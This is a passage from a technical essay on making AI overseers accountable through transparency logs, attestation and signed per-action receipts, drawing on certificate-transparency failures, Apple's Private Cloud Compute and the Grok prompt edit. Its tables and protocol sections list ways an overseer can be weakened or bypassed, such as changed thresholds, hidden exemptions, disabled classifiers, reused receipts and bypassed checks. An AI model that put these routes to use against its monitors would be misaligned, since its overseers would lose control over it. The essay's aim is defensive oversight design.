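In 2023, Filippo Valsorda proposed an alternative called a static log, which publishes its tree as ordinary files called tiles. Each tile contains 256 certificates or 256 hashes from one level of the tree. A full tile never changes, so any file host can serve it, and the reader does the computing instead of the log. Since 256 is 2⁸, a reader can work out eight levels of the tree from one tile of hashes. For a log of a billion entries, an inclusion proof requires downloading a few 8-kilobyte files instead of 960 bytes, which is still a small download.

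Let's Encrypt's static logs also return a receipt only after adding the submission to the tree. The CA waits slightly longer, but the log can't issue a receipt for an entry that it later fails to add. The receipt includes the entry's position, so a reader can find the right tiles without having the log search for them. Other static logs could assign a position first and publish the entry shortly afterwards, so Chrome allows them a merge delay of up to one minute, under rules that DeBlasio (2025) announced in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. For overseers, a log that publishes before it issues a receipt seems the better model, if agents can tolerate the wait.

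Older logs and the newer static logs coexist in 2026. Let's Encrypt made its older logs, called Oak, read-only in December 2025. In January, McPherrin (2026) announced in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* that Let's Encrypt was starting to shut them down. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only static logs, named Sycamore and Willow, for production use. Chrome at first required every certificate to have at least one receipt from an older-type log, in case the new software failed. By November 2025 it had approved static logs from three operators. DeBlasio (2025) then proposed in *Discussion* that Chrome drop the requirement, a change that could take full effect in mid-March 2026 at the earliest. Chrome has said it will accept new logs of the older type until at least the end of 2026.

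MerkleMap, a service for searching the logs, has refused to support static logs. Its *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes Let's Encrypt's costs. It calculates that storing 20 terabytes in an Amazon database costs $27,600 a year and that the whole database service should cost no more than $200,000. These figures may underestimate the load from readers, which Aas describes as a recurring problem. Even if MerkleMap is right, static files would probably be cheaper.

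A proposal at the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, would replace the receipts in a certificate with an inclusion proof. Browsers could then check for themselves that the certificate was in a log, without revealing to the log which site the user was visiting.

### How logs have failed

Andrew Ayer runs Cert Spotter, a service that watches logs for wrongful certificates. His *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases, the log had issued receipts for certificates it never added. Another five were missed merge deadlines, five were outages lasting several days, and four involved tree heads that contradicted the rest of the log. The other three were data loss, a corrupted entry and a suspected key theft.

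Only the suspected theft involved an attacker, so error is the main cause of failure for logs, as it is for CAs. Test systems again caused trouble. In 2016 an operator used a live log's signing key on a test log, and in 2020 an operator connected a test log to a live log's data store.

Consistency proofs have exposed some of these failures. Ayer reported in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* (November 2020) that the Trust Asia 2021 log had signed tree heads for 228,935 and 455,962 entries but could not supply a valid proof connecting them. The entries Cert Spotter had downloaded also produced a different root hash from the one in the earlier tree head.

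### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter computed the root hash of the first 65,569,149 entries in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log and got a different result from the one the log had signed. Google's monitoring also detected the problem. Andrew Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) traces the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, where one of the 256 bits in the leaf hash had flipped before the log signed the tree head. Ayer confirmed this by flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn until the result matched the tree. The cause was probably a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. Ayer posted both versions of the hash to the mailing list for log policy, showing that the first byte was 182 instead of 183.

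The certificate was intact, but DigiCert had no workable way to repair the log. Finding another certificate that matched the wrong hash was impractical, and signing a second tree head for the same number of entries would have looked exactly like an attempt to rewrite the log. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) announced that from 21 July, Chrome would require certificates in this log to be in another currently approved log as well. O'Brien added that there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault.

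Websites kept working because their certificates also carried receipts from other logs. An AI company that relied on a single log to record its overseer's decisions would have no such backup, and one flipped bit could force it to start a new log.

### A key that may have been stolen

On the evening of 2 May 2020, intruders broke into the systems behind another DigiCert log, CT2, through a recently disclosed flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. DigiCert discovered the intrusion the next day, and Rowley (2020) announced it within hours in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. The intruders could have used Salt to obtain the log's signing key. DigiCert doubted that they had, because the intruders were running other services on the machines and did not hide their presence. But it could not rule this out, and Rowley wrote that it was safer to assume the key had been stolen.

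A thief with the key could sign receipts for certificates the log had never published. Changing old entries unnoticed would have been much harder, because other people already had copies of the earlier tree heads. Rowley could name the last tree head from before the break-in, and everything it covered was still verifiable.

Chrome retired CT2, so a certificate with a CT2 receipt also needed one from a log that was still approved. O'Brien (2020) explained in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome responds to nearly every log incident in the same way because it cannot tell accidental misbehaviour from deliberate misbehaviour. Rejecting CT2's receipts outright would have broken millions of certificates. One reader objected that receipts from the first 24 hours or so after the break-in would still count towards the number a certificate needs. O'Brien replied that an earlier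 cut-off would not have protected anyone, because every certificate already needed a receipt from another log.

### Missed deadlines

Google's Aviator log normally added entries within about an hour and a half. On 16 October 2016 the delay reached 26.2 hours, more than two hours over the limit. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, blamed both a few high-volume users who submitted certificates faster than the log could process them and a safeguard against flooding that did not activate in time. Google's automated monitoring detected the problem. The entry ranges in the report add up to about 183,000 late entries.

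In the discussion that followed, Ben Laurie, who co-wrote the standard, argued that Chrome's policy was impossible to comply with. A log that receives valid certificates too quickly must either fall behind or turn some away, and the policy forbade both. Ryan Sleevi of Chrome disagreed, because the policy required logs to be available only 99% of the time, which left some room to turn certificates away. Sleevi (2016), in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion*, decided that one missed deadline did not justify disqualifying Aviator. Google nevertheless agreed to freeze the log from 1 December, to avoid the impression that Chrome was favouring a Google log.

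Missed deadlines have become more common, with one in 2024 and three in 2025 by Ayer's count. In 2024, a Sectigo log was running about 28 hours behind when Ayer reported it in *Sabre 2025h1 MMD violation* (2024). *TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations* (Yang, 2025) reports that two logs run by the Chinese CA TrustAsia fell behind in July 2025 after a surge in submissions and downloads. Ayer recommends that logs sign and store a new tree head before returning any receipt, keep their data in tiles and guard against configuration mistakes. Ayer estimates that these changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

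A log can add an entry late without breaking its promise. In May 2026, Ayer found entries that had apparently missed the deadline in a log awaiting approval, but the operator said it had never sent receipts for them. Ayer (2026) noted in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* that Chrome's deadline applies only to certificates for which the log has issued a receipt. An overseer's log would need an equally precise rule about when a decision counts as recorded.

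### What a log guarantees

Readers can check that an entry is in the log, that the operator has only added entries, and that everyone is seeing the same log. For the last check, readers have to compare what they have each been shown, because an operator could keep two versions that are each internally consistent. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes these checks on the operator from reading the entries and judging whether they are correct.

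If the operator passes all three checks, a reader knows that a statement was in the log when the operator signed a given tree head, and that nobody has changed or removed the statement since. The date is less certain than the wording, because the operator sets the timestamps. But if an outsider has saved a tree head that covers the entry, the entry cannot be newer than that saved copy.

The log does not show that the statement was true. DigiNotar's false certificate for Google would have been a valid entry. Similarly, an entry recording that an overseer approved the deletion of some temporary files would prove that nobody rewrote the approval afterwards, but not that the files were temporary or that the agent deleted only those files.

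The log also does not show that the record is complete, because it contains only what someone submitted. If Anthropic had kept a public log of the requests its classifier blocked on the contractor system, that log would have passed every check even while the classifier was off and the log stayed empty.

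## Recording which overseer is running

On Anthropic's contractor system, a log entry that named only the classifier's model would have been accurate all year, even though the classifier was blocking nothing. A useful entry has to identify everything that determines what the overseer lets through.

### What determines an overseer's behaviour

For most overseers, six parts matter. The changes in the middle column are invented.

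| Part | A change that would weaken the overseer | A related real case |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Retraining on examples that label some dangerous requests as harmless | Anthropic's retrained biology classifier |
| Instructions | A new sentence saying that the user has approved all deletions | The Codex reviewer's customisable policy |
| Thresholds | Blocking at scores above 0.95 instead of 0.5 | The deliberately cautious tuning of Fable 5's classifiers |
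| List of exceptions | An extra account on the list of exempt customers | The vetted organisations that may use Mythos 5 |
| Surrounding code | Cutting off long commands, so that the classifier never reads the end | The switch on Anthropic's contractor system |
| Traffic covered | Sending one internal service's requests straight to the model | The OpenAI runs that earlier monitoring did not reach |

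In every row, the other five parts could stay byte-for-byte identical. For example, many classifiers score each request and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. A request that scores 0.9 fails with a threshold of 0.5 but passes with a threshold of 0.95, even though the hash of the weights is the same.

The surrounding code selects which parts of a conversation the overseer sees and determines whether an action goes ahead when the overseer crashes or takes too long to answer. It also sets the numerical precision of the model's arithmetic, which can change the result in a borderline case.

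The hardest part to record is which traffic the overseer covers, because another component usually decides which requests to send it. Even a perfect description of the overseer's machine contains no information about requests that never reached it.

An entry for an AI monitor that reviews an agent's commands might look like this:

```
overseer:          command reviewer, production
weights:           SHA-256 of the list of model files
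instructions:      SHA-256 of the policy text
thresholds:        salted hash
exceptions:        salted hash; 14 accounts
code:              SHA-256 of the server's software image
runtime settings:  SHA-256 of the settings file
traffic covered:   all shell commands and web requests
                   from agents in production
in force from:     14 November 2026, 09:00 UTC
replaces:          entry 1204
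approved by:       signatures of two named employees
```

A company may want to keep its thresholds secret, and a plain hash would not hide them. A threshold with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matched, much as anyone could find eMudhra's keys by trying 255 numbers. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string, called a salt, before hashing:

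salted hash = SHA-256(salt ‖ threshold)

Outsiders can't guess the salt. If the company later gives an auditor the salt and the threshold, the auditor can recompute the hash, and the company can't pass off a different threshold as the original.

One entry per overseer won't be enough where customers can change the policy, as they can with Codex. Each customer's version would need its own entry or its own hash, and the record of each decision would have to point to the right one.

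### From build to hash to check

Programmers already use logs to make sure that everyone receives the same software. The programming language Go has a public log called the checksum database, and its tools consult it by default:

1. An author publishes a new version of a module, which is a package of source code that other programmers can use.
2. The database hashes the module's files and adds an entry with the module's name, version and hash.
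3. A programmer's Go tool downloads the module, possibly from some other server, and hashes what arrives.
4. The tool fetches the log entry, checks the proofs that the entry is in the log and that the log has only grown, and stops if the two hashes differ.

An attacker who sends one victim a doctored copy fails at the last step. But if the module's author put malicious code into it, every check succeeds and everyone receives the same malicious code. Transparency.dev points out that anyone can also search the database for a module version with two different hashes, without inside knowledge.

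Go modules are source code, which the recipient compiles. Most software arrives already compiled, so the recipient also needs to know whether the program matches its published source. The log for the firmware of USB Armory, a computer the size of a memory stick, records the exact version of the source, the build tools and the hash of the finished program, so that anyone can repeat the build and compare the result. This requires a reproducible build, which produces the same bytes every time. The code around an overseer could meet that standard, but in practice its weights could not, because repeating a large training run is expensive and rarely gives identical numbers. A hash of the weights shows that they have not changed, but not what data produced them.

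Sigstore, a signing service widely used for open-source software, logs who signed what, but only the owner of an identity can tell whether a signature under it is false. An overseer's log would have the same limitation. An outsider could see when the company changed its reviewer's instructions, but only the company would know whether anyone had authorised the change.

Tools for signing AI models also exist. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a program that hashes each file of a model, lists the hashes and signs the list, either with an ordinary key or through Sigstore. Nvidia signs models in its public catalogue this way. Someone who downloads a signed model can detect swapped or damaged files before running the model.

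Signing a model's files helps only people who have those files. Fable 5's classifiers run on servers that Anthropic controls, so a user has nothing to hash. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't publish hashes of them either, and a customer who calls a model by the same name on two days can't be sure of getting the same model. In 2026, signing is therefore useful to a company that downloads an open-weight overseer and runs it on its own machines, but it does little for people whose requests are judged by a closed overseer.

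### Grok's published instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person responsible had got around xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for a similar episode in February.

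xAI promised stricter reviews and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. Publication lets outsiders judge the official text, and they may well find bad ideas in it. But nothing connects the file on GitHub to the servers that run Grok. If someone repeated the May edit on the live system alone, the public copy would stay the same and its readers would go on reviewing instructions that were no longer in use.

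People quickly noticed the change to Grok's instructions because it affected answers that anyone could read. A sentence telling an overseer to approve every command from one account would produce no strange public answers, so detecting it would take evidence from the server itself.

### How a server proves what it is running

Attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, about which software the chip is running. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and stores the hashes where later software can't overwrite them. The chip signs these hashes, called measurements, with a key that should never leave the hardware. In Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, the server is called the attester, and the outside system that checks the evidence is called the verifier. The verifier normally sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in its signature,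 so that a server can't replay an old statement from before someone changed its software.

The verifier then needs to know which measurements are acceptable. A private list would work technically, but its owner could add anything. A public log lets the verifier insist on software that outsiders have a chance to inspect.

Apple built this combination into Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. PCC is designed for privacy and isn't an overseer, but it is a close working model of what an overseer would need, because millions of devices have to decide whether to rely on a server they can't see into. In *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Mortensen (2025) distinguishes a company's promise about how it handles data from technical limits on what it can do, and PCC tries to provide those limits.

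### What Private Cloud Compute logs and what devices refuse

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (PCC) describes an append-only log in which Apple publishes the measurements of all code running on PCC. Apple also promises to release each production software image, including the operating system, for public inspection within 90 days of the log entry, or once relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. Until then, outsiders may know only a release's hash. Three months would be a long time to rely on an overseer whose software nobody outside the company had examined.

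A request goes through these steps:

1. The device sends its request for servers through a relay that another company runs, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
2. A load balancer, which distributes work among servers, proposes a small group of them.
3. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation, and looks for the attested measurements among the releases in the log.
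4. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.

A server with an invalid certificate or unlisted software receives no data it can decrypt. This protection therefore doesn't depend on Apple's staff noticing a problem and acting on it. A tool server could be equally strict about an AI agent's commands by accepting only approvals signed with a key held by an attested, publicly logged overseer.

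PCC also makes it hard to target a particular user. The load balancer doesn't receive the user's identity, so an attacker who had taken over one server couldn't steer a chosen user to it. The same design would stop a company from quietly sending a favoured customer to a laxer overseer. It would be awkward to combine with legitimate exceptions, though, because an overseer that gives vetted organisations more freedom has to identify them.

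Apple tries to protect the hardware as well. Before sealing each server, it photographs the components at high resolution and fits a switch that detects tampering. The server receives a certificate only after several Apple teams check it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. The servers have no remote shell, the tool administrators normally use to log in and change things.

Outsiders can test some of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for listing releases, checking the log's consistency, downloading the software and running a slightly modified version on a Mac. Apple also published the source code of some security components. It offers up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attack.

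In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia's AI chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two added safeguards. An append-only ledger records every Google machine in the system, and attestation of the most sensitive components relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor shouldn't be enough to fake it. Apple said at the time that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

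### What attestation leaves open

The chip's owner and the software's publisher may be the same company. When Apple announced PCC, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also writes the software on the phone that checks the attestation. Using chips from independent vendors reduces the problem of who owns the keys, but it doesn't stop a company from writing the software that does the checking.

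Knowing which program is running is also different from knowing what it does. Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* with a small simulation of PCC's checks. Their interest was an Apple service that develops raw photographs on PCC to prove that a real camera took them. They built two programs that processed photographs in the same way and put the measurements of both in a log. One program also secretly stored a gradient, the set of adjustments that training on the photograph would make to a model.

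Across 27 photographs, both programs passed every check and returned identical files. The stored gradient took up about 48 KB, and Husain and Nguyen could reconstruct the program's 64 × 64-pixel input from it almost perfectly. In the kind of layer they used, the adjustment to each weight is the input value multiplied by an error term, which also appears separately in the gradient. Dividing the adjustment by the error term gives back the input.

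The experiment used no Apple servers and is not evidence that Apple keeps anyone's photographs. Its two programs had different measurements, so anyone who read the log and inspected both could have caught the dishonest one. The client accepted that program because it was set to trust anything in the log. An overseer with a hidden exception would pass in the same way until somebody examined it, so the log has to give readers a way to find the software as well as its hash. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) likewise argues that attestation alone can't rule out flaws or backdoors, and proposes graded levels of openness to outside review.

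A server's behaviour may differ from its published source code. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the Private Cloud Compute (PCC) software on Apple devices and sent altered requests to Apple's servers. Each request carries a long-lived token showing that the device is allowed to use PCC. Apple's published code checks the signature on this token, but the servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros, so the check appeared to be switched off. The servers also accepted tokens meant for single use two to five times. An attacker would still have needed a valid single-use token, and the tests did not expose anybody's requests.

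Apple may have turned the signature check off through a setting, though Dittmar and colleagues did not establish how. The contents list of Apple's security guide, which ConductAtlas reproduces, mentions properties that Apple can configure while a server is running and assets that it can distribute from the cloud. Changing these would not necessarily change a hash of the software image, so the sample entry above has a separate line for runtime settings. PCC also has no reproducible builds, so researchers can't confirm that the source Apple has published produces the programs it ships.

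Apple's commitment to log measurements covers code, which makes sense for privacy because code is what stores or sends data. But in an overseer built on a language model, most of the judgement lies in the weights, so a log of code would miss the most important part. Outsiders can look for changes in a model by repeating old questions. Dittmar and colleagues did this between December 2025 and early March 2026 and found that PCC's answers stayed the same, even though Apple had announced a new model in January. Such a test would detect a wholesale replacement but could easily miss a small change confined to one topic.

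### Google's version relied on an auditor first

Google's Private AI Compute, from November 2025, has much the same purpose as PCC, but its first release relied more on an auditor's judgement. Google said an external auditor had validated the design and that it planned to add further transparency and attestation mechanisms to allow deeper independent checks. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 21 person-days reviewing the architecture and another 64 reviewing selected components, including the attestation and encryption between servers and the cryptography of a system called T-Log.

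The advantage of Google's approach is that experts examined how the system behaves, which measurements can't show. But the review describes the system as it was in 2025, while a user's phone that compares today's server with today's log can detect a change the same day. An overseer would benefit from both. The auditor would examine a particular configuration, and the relying party would check that it is still in use.

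### When the operator owns the machines

In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the attestation hardware in common Intel and AMD processors. They fitted a small circuit board, built from parts costing around $1,000 or less, between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but in these designs the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted result. The teams could work out secrets inside the protected area by watching or manipulating those results. In some attacks they recovered the attestation key, which lets its holder sign a statement that a server is running approved software when it is not. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope for these products.

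This may be tolerable for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider. The provider's guards keep strangers away from the machines, and the provider would lose a great deal if customers caught it cheating. But when an AI developer runs its own overseer, attestation is supposed to check the developer, which has physical access to the machines.

Attestation is still useful for developers' own overseers. It would expose a forgotten switch or a mistaken update, as long as the measurements covered the settings. It would also expose a change by an intruder or an employee who had only remote access. On the evidence from certificate authorities and their logs, errors like these are far more common than elaborate deception. But on current hardware, attestation can't convince a sceptical outsider that a determined owner is honest.

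Another company could house the machines, or the verifier could require chips from two vendors, as Apple does for some components in Google's data centres. A ledger of approved machines should also help, because the verifier could then reject a key extracted from a chip bought elsewhere.

A more radical option does not rely on the operator's processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes the traffic of an AI cluster and passes the hashes to a separate verification cluster. The operator keeps the inputs and outputs that belong to each hash, and the verifiers can later rerun the model to see whether it gives the recorded outputs. The operator and verifiers have to choose how much traffic each hash covers, because covering more traffic per hash reduces storage but increases the recomputation needed to check one. A hash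 for every network packet would mean storing an enormous number of hashes, while checking a monthly hash would mean repeating a month's work.

Rerunning an overseer would test its weights, instructions and thresholds together, regardless of what the chip reported. But the verifiers would need a copy of the overseer, and they would have to reproduce its outputs closely enough to tell a different configuration from ordinary rounding differences between machines.

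### Lists that have to stay secret

Some of an overseer's configuration can't go into a public log. A list of the phrases that trigger a weapons filter would help people evade the filter, and a list of exempt customers might expose business relationships. Publishing a hash of such a list makes later changes to it detectable, but doesn't show whether its contents are legitimate.

Apple faced this problem in August 2021, when it announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service. Before uploading a photo, the phone would have computed a fingerprint of it, designed to survive edits such as resizing, and compared that with a list of fingerprints of known images. Cryptography would have kept the phone from reading the list or learning the result, and Apple would have learned about matches only once an account had about 30.

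Critics objected that a government could press Apple to add other images, such as political ones, and no user would know. Apple replied that it would include only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. It also said it would publish a hash of the encrypted list so that users could confirm they all had the same list. Researchers soon constructed pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022.

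*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents protocols that let the public check such a system without seeing the list. In one of them, simplified here, outside organisations that may lawfully hold the images check the entries and sign the encrypted list, and a phone accepts the list only if it has enough of their signatures. Users then know who vouches for the list, but they still have to trust that those organisations have not colluded or come under pressure from the same government.

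A second protocol proves that a particular lawful image is not on the list. The elliptic-curve arithmetic behind eMudhra's keys illustrates how this can work. Suppose the operator turns each listed image into a point P on the curve and publishes k × P, where k is a secret number. Users can't test their own photos against this list, because they don't know k. If a newspaper asks about a famous protest photograph, whose point is Q, the operator publishes k × Q, along with a proof that it used the same k as for the list. Anyone can then search the list for k × Q. If k × Q is missing, the photograph isn't on the list, and the public has learned nothing about the other entries. The operator would have to limit such requests, since someone who could submit any image could gradually find out which images are listed.

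The third protocol ensures that users eventually learn of false matches. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't settle whether people should trust the list or the system that uses it.

These methods could suit the parts of an overseer that are lists. Outside groups could certify a set of forbidden chemical names, and a company could prove that a given customer is not among the exempt accounts. A learned classifier has no list of forbidden requests to certify. Its operator could prove how it classifies one exact sentence, but a slightly different wording might get a different result.

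## Recording decisions and refusing those that were not recorded

A log contains only what someone submits to it. CAs submit almost every certificate they issue because browsers reject certificates that lack a receipt from a log. Visitors to a website with a rejected certificate see an error page, so the certificate is useless to the website.

Ristic (2026), in *The Certificate Transparency Visibility Gap*, points out that the Baseline Requirements, the industry's main rulebook for issuing certificates, mention precertificates but never tell CAs to use the logs. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a CA that issues a certificate with too few receipts hasn't misissued it, but Chrome won't accept the certificate.

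### What each browser requires

Chrome requires logging for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to Google. Apple requires it for those issued from 15 October 2018, according to DigiCert (2018). Firefox began enforcing it much later, on desktop from version 135 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*) and on Android from version 145 (Mozilla, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4*). Treitz found by testing that Microsoft's Edge also enforces logging, but could find no public policy for it.

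| | Chrome | Safari | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of enforcement | May 2018 | October 2018 | February 2025 (desktop), version 145 (Android) |
| Receipts for a certificate valid for up to 180 days | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Receipts for a longer-lived certificate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distinct log operators among them | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Days without a fresh list of logs before enforcement stops | 70 | 60 | 70 |

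*Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (Wilson, 2021) gives the number of receipts Apple requires, and Treitz's 2026 survey of browsers gives the same figures. Wilson's reason for the two-operator rule was that a single operator could sign every receipt and publish nothing. Chrome required at least one receipt from a Google log until *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) replaced that requirement with the present rule for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. Treitz counts seven trusted log operators for Chrome and Firefox and eight for Safari, and a CA that wanted to hide a certificate from log watchers would need help from two of them.

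Announcing that a rule is enforced doesn't prove that it is. In November 2025 a user called hello reported in *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent* that Firefox for Android 145 had opened a test site whose certificate carried no receipts, while the desktop version refused to. Two days later nobody had confirmed the report. The test is still a good one, and anyone could run the equivalent on a tool server by sending it a harmless action without a receipt to see whether it refuses.

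### Software that never checks

The eMudhra case showed how much software ignores the logs, and Ristic notes that mail servers also ignore them when exchanging messages with each other. Apple's own networking libraries do check. Android apps could opt in to checking from Android 16, and Google planned to make it the default for apps built for Android 17. In August 2026, *4 new ways Android is protecting your network connections* (Bonné and Huang, 2026) described default checking as one of Android 17's new protections.

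Google has started to close the gap by setting logging rules for CAs. Since 15 June 2026, its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required CAs to put every precertificate in at least one log before issuing the certificate. It only recommends logging the final certificate. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a certificate if the CA never signed a precertificate for it. An intruder at a CA would ignore the rule anyway, so its main effect will probably be that honest CAs log certificates they used to leave out.

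An overseer's log would have the same gap. It would be complete only for tool servers that refuse to act without a receipt, and an attacker would look for a server that acts without one.

### An approval that works only once it is in the log

Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder of old backups. The overseer's verdict could be a short signed record:

```
number:       88412
action:       SHA-256 of the exact command
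              and of any script it runs
verdict:      approve
overseer:     entry 1205 in the configuration log
valid for:    one use, within 60 seconds
signature:    by the overseer's key
```

The approval would then go through five steps, each of which someone could get around.

| Step | Who could get around it |
|---|---|
| The tool server sends the exact command to the overseer | An administrator who gives the agent a second route, such as its own login to the storage service |
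| The overseer signs a verdict | Anyone who has the signing key and signs approvals without running the overseer |
| The overseer's server sends a salted hash of the verdict to the log | The company, by leaving out denials |
| The log adds the hash and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof | The log's operator, by showing outsiders a different log |
| The tool server checks everything and runs the command | An administrator who turns the check off |

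Attestation makes the second of these harder, because it can tie the signing key to a server that runs the published software. The two-operator rule helps with the fourth.

In the last step, the tool server checks the overseer's signature and the receipt. It also hashes the command it is about to run and compares the result with the hash in the verdict. Without that comparison, an agent could get approval for a harmless command and attach the receipt to a harmful one. The hash has to cover more than the command's text, because if the overseer approves "run cleanup.sh" and the agent then rewrites the script, the text and its hash stay the same. The one-use rule prevents an agent with permission to make one payment from making it ten times.

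The company has to log every approval, because an approval has no effect until it has a receipt. But it could leave out every denial without breaking anything, because a denied action never runs and needs no receipt. Someone the overseer wrongly blocked would then have no record to cite. One remedy is to attach a receipt to the notice that tells the user about the block, and to have the user's software raise an error if the receipt is missing.

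### Who has a reason to refuse

On the web, the browser belongs to the person a false certificate would harm. Some AI systems are arranged similarly. For example, a bank that receives payment orders from its customers' agents has its own reasons to reject an order without a recorded approval. But if an agent's developer also runs the tool server, the refusal depends on the company whose omissions the log is supposed to expose.

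Misuse classifiers such as those on Fable 5 are the worst fit for this approach, because the user receives the answer, and a user who wants help with a weapon would gladly accept an unrecorded one. The developer's servers would have to refuse unrecorded answers instead, which brings back the problem of trusting the developer.

Research designs differ in who writes the record. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request writes it. The service checks the agent's authorisation, performs or refuses the action, signs an encrypted receipt and submits it to a log, which returns an inclusion proof. The agent's operator can't suppress the entry by tampering with its own systems. But the action comes before the entry, so the design documents an unapproved action without preventing it.

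*Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) is closer to the browser's rule. Its prototype wraps each tool call in a layer that signs a receipt, and a separate verifier rejects any action that lacks one. The paper concludes that an agent cannot act undetected, but this is true only if the agent cannot bypass the layer.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) aims more narrowly to catch a language model that invents the result of a tool call. The software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call with a key the model never sees. The signature is an HMAC, which uses the same secret key for signing and checking. This is fine inside one company but wouldn't work for public accountability, because an outsider who could check a receipt could also forge one.

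### A billion verdicts a day

CAs issue tens of millions of certificates a day, according to Treitz. A large AI company's overseers might produce far more verdicts than that. If they produced a billion a day (an invented round number), storing a 32-byte hash for each would take 32 gigabytes a day, or about 11.7 terabytes a year. Storing the tree's inner hashes as well would roughly double this. The log would have to accept about 11,600 entries a second.

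Storing the hashes would be cheap. At MerkleMap's price for an Amazon database, 11.7 terabytes would cost about $16,000 a year. The verdicts take more room: if each full record took 2 kilobytes, the company would store another 2 terabytes a day on its own machines. Proofs also add traffic, since a billion of them at 960 bytes each total 960 gigabytes.

The company could instead publish only the tree heads. If it published one a minute, the root hashes for a day's 1,440 tree heads would take up 46 kilobytes, small enough for anyone to keep. Each new tree head would cover about 694,000 more verdicts. Because a tree head includes the number of entries, readers could still see how many verdicts there were, and the company could not rewrite an old one without detection. But readers would no longer have their own copy of the hashes, so they would depend on the company to produce each proof. If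 it claimed to have lost the data, nobody else could supply it.

Publishing the hashes seems worth 32 gigabytes a day for a company of that size. A smaller developer could reasonably start with tree heads.

### How long an agent would wait

If a log signs one tree head a minute, each verdict is delayed by an average of 30 seconds until an inclusion proof is available. An agent that needed 200 approvals in a session would spend about 100 minutes waiting, and its user would soon turn the overseer off.

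If the log signed a tree head every tenth of a second, the average wait would fall to 50 milliseconds, or 10 seconds over the whole session. Messages to and from the log would add some time, and a tool server that required receipts from two operators would have to wait for the slower one. These figures are calculated rather than measured, but an overseer that is itself a language model probably takes longer than 50 milliseconds to reach its verdict. Outsiders could still receive one tree head a minute, with a consistency proof to show that it includes the ones in between.

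A tool server could also act on the log's promise alone to include a decision when the action is easy to undo, such as editing a file under version control, and wait for proof of inclusion before a deletion or a payment. Someone would then have to classify actions correctly, and that classification would become part of the overseer's configuration.

### When the log is unreachable

A browser can open a website without contacting a log, but it needs a recent list of the logs it should recognise. Chrome stops enforcing the rule if it has had no fresh list for 70 days. Google says this lets new logs come into use within a fixed time, because an outdated copy of Chrome would otherwise reject certificates from logs missing from its list. Apple's devices behave similarly after 60 days, as Bailey Basile of Apple explained in reply to Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's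 CT Policy*. Both companies chose to let connections proceed when the list is out of date, which gives up some protection on the devices that update least.

A tool server would face that choice far more often, because it needs a new receipt for every action. If it proceeds without one, anyone who can block its connection to the log can have actions carried out without being recorded. Browsers' revocation checks had the same weakness in 2011. If the tool server refuses to act without a receipt, a log outage stops every agent, possibly halfway through moving a customer's data.

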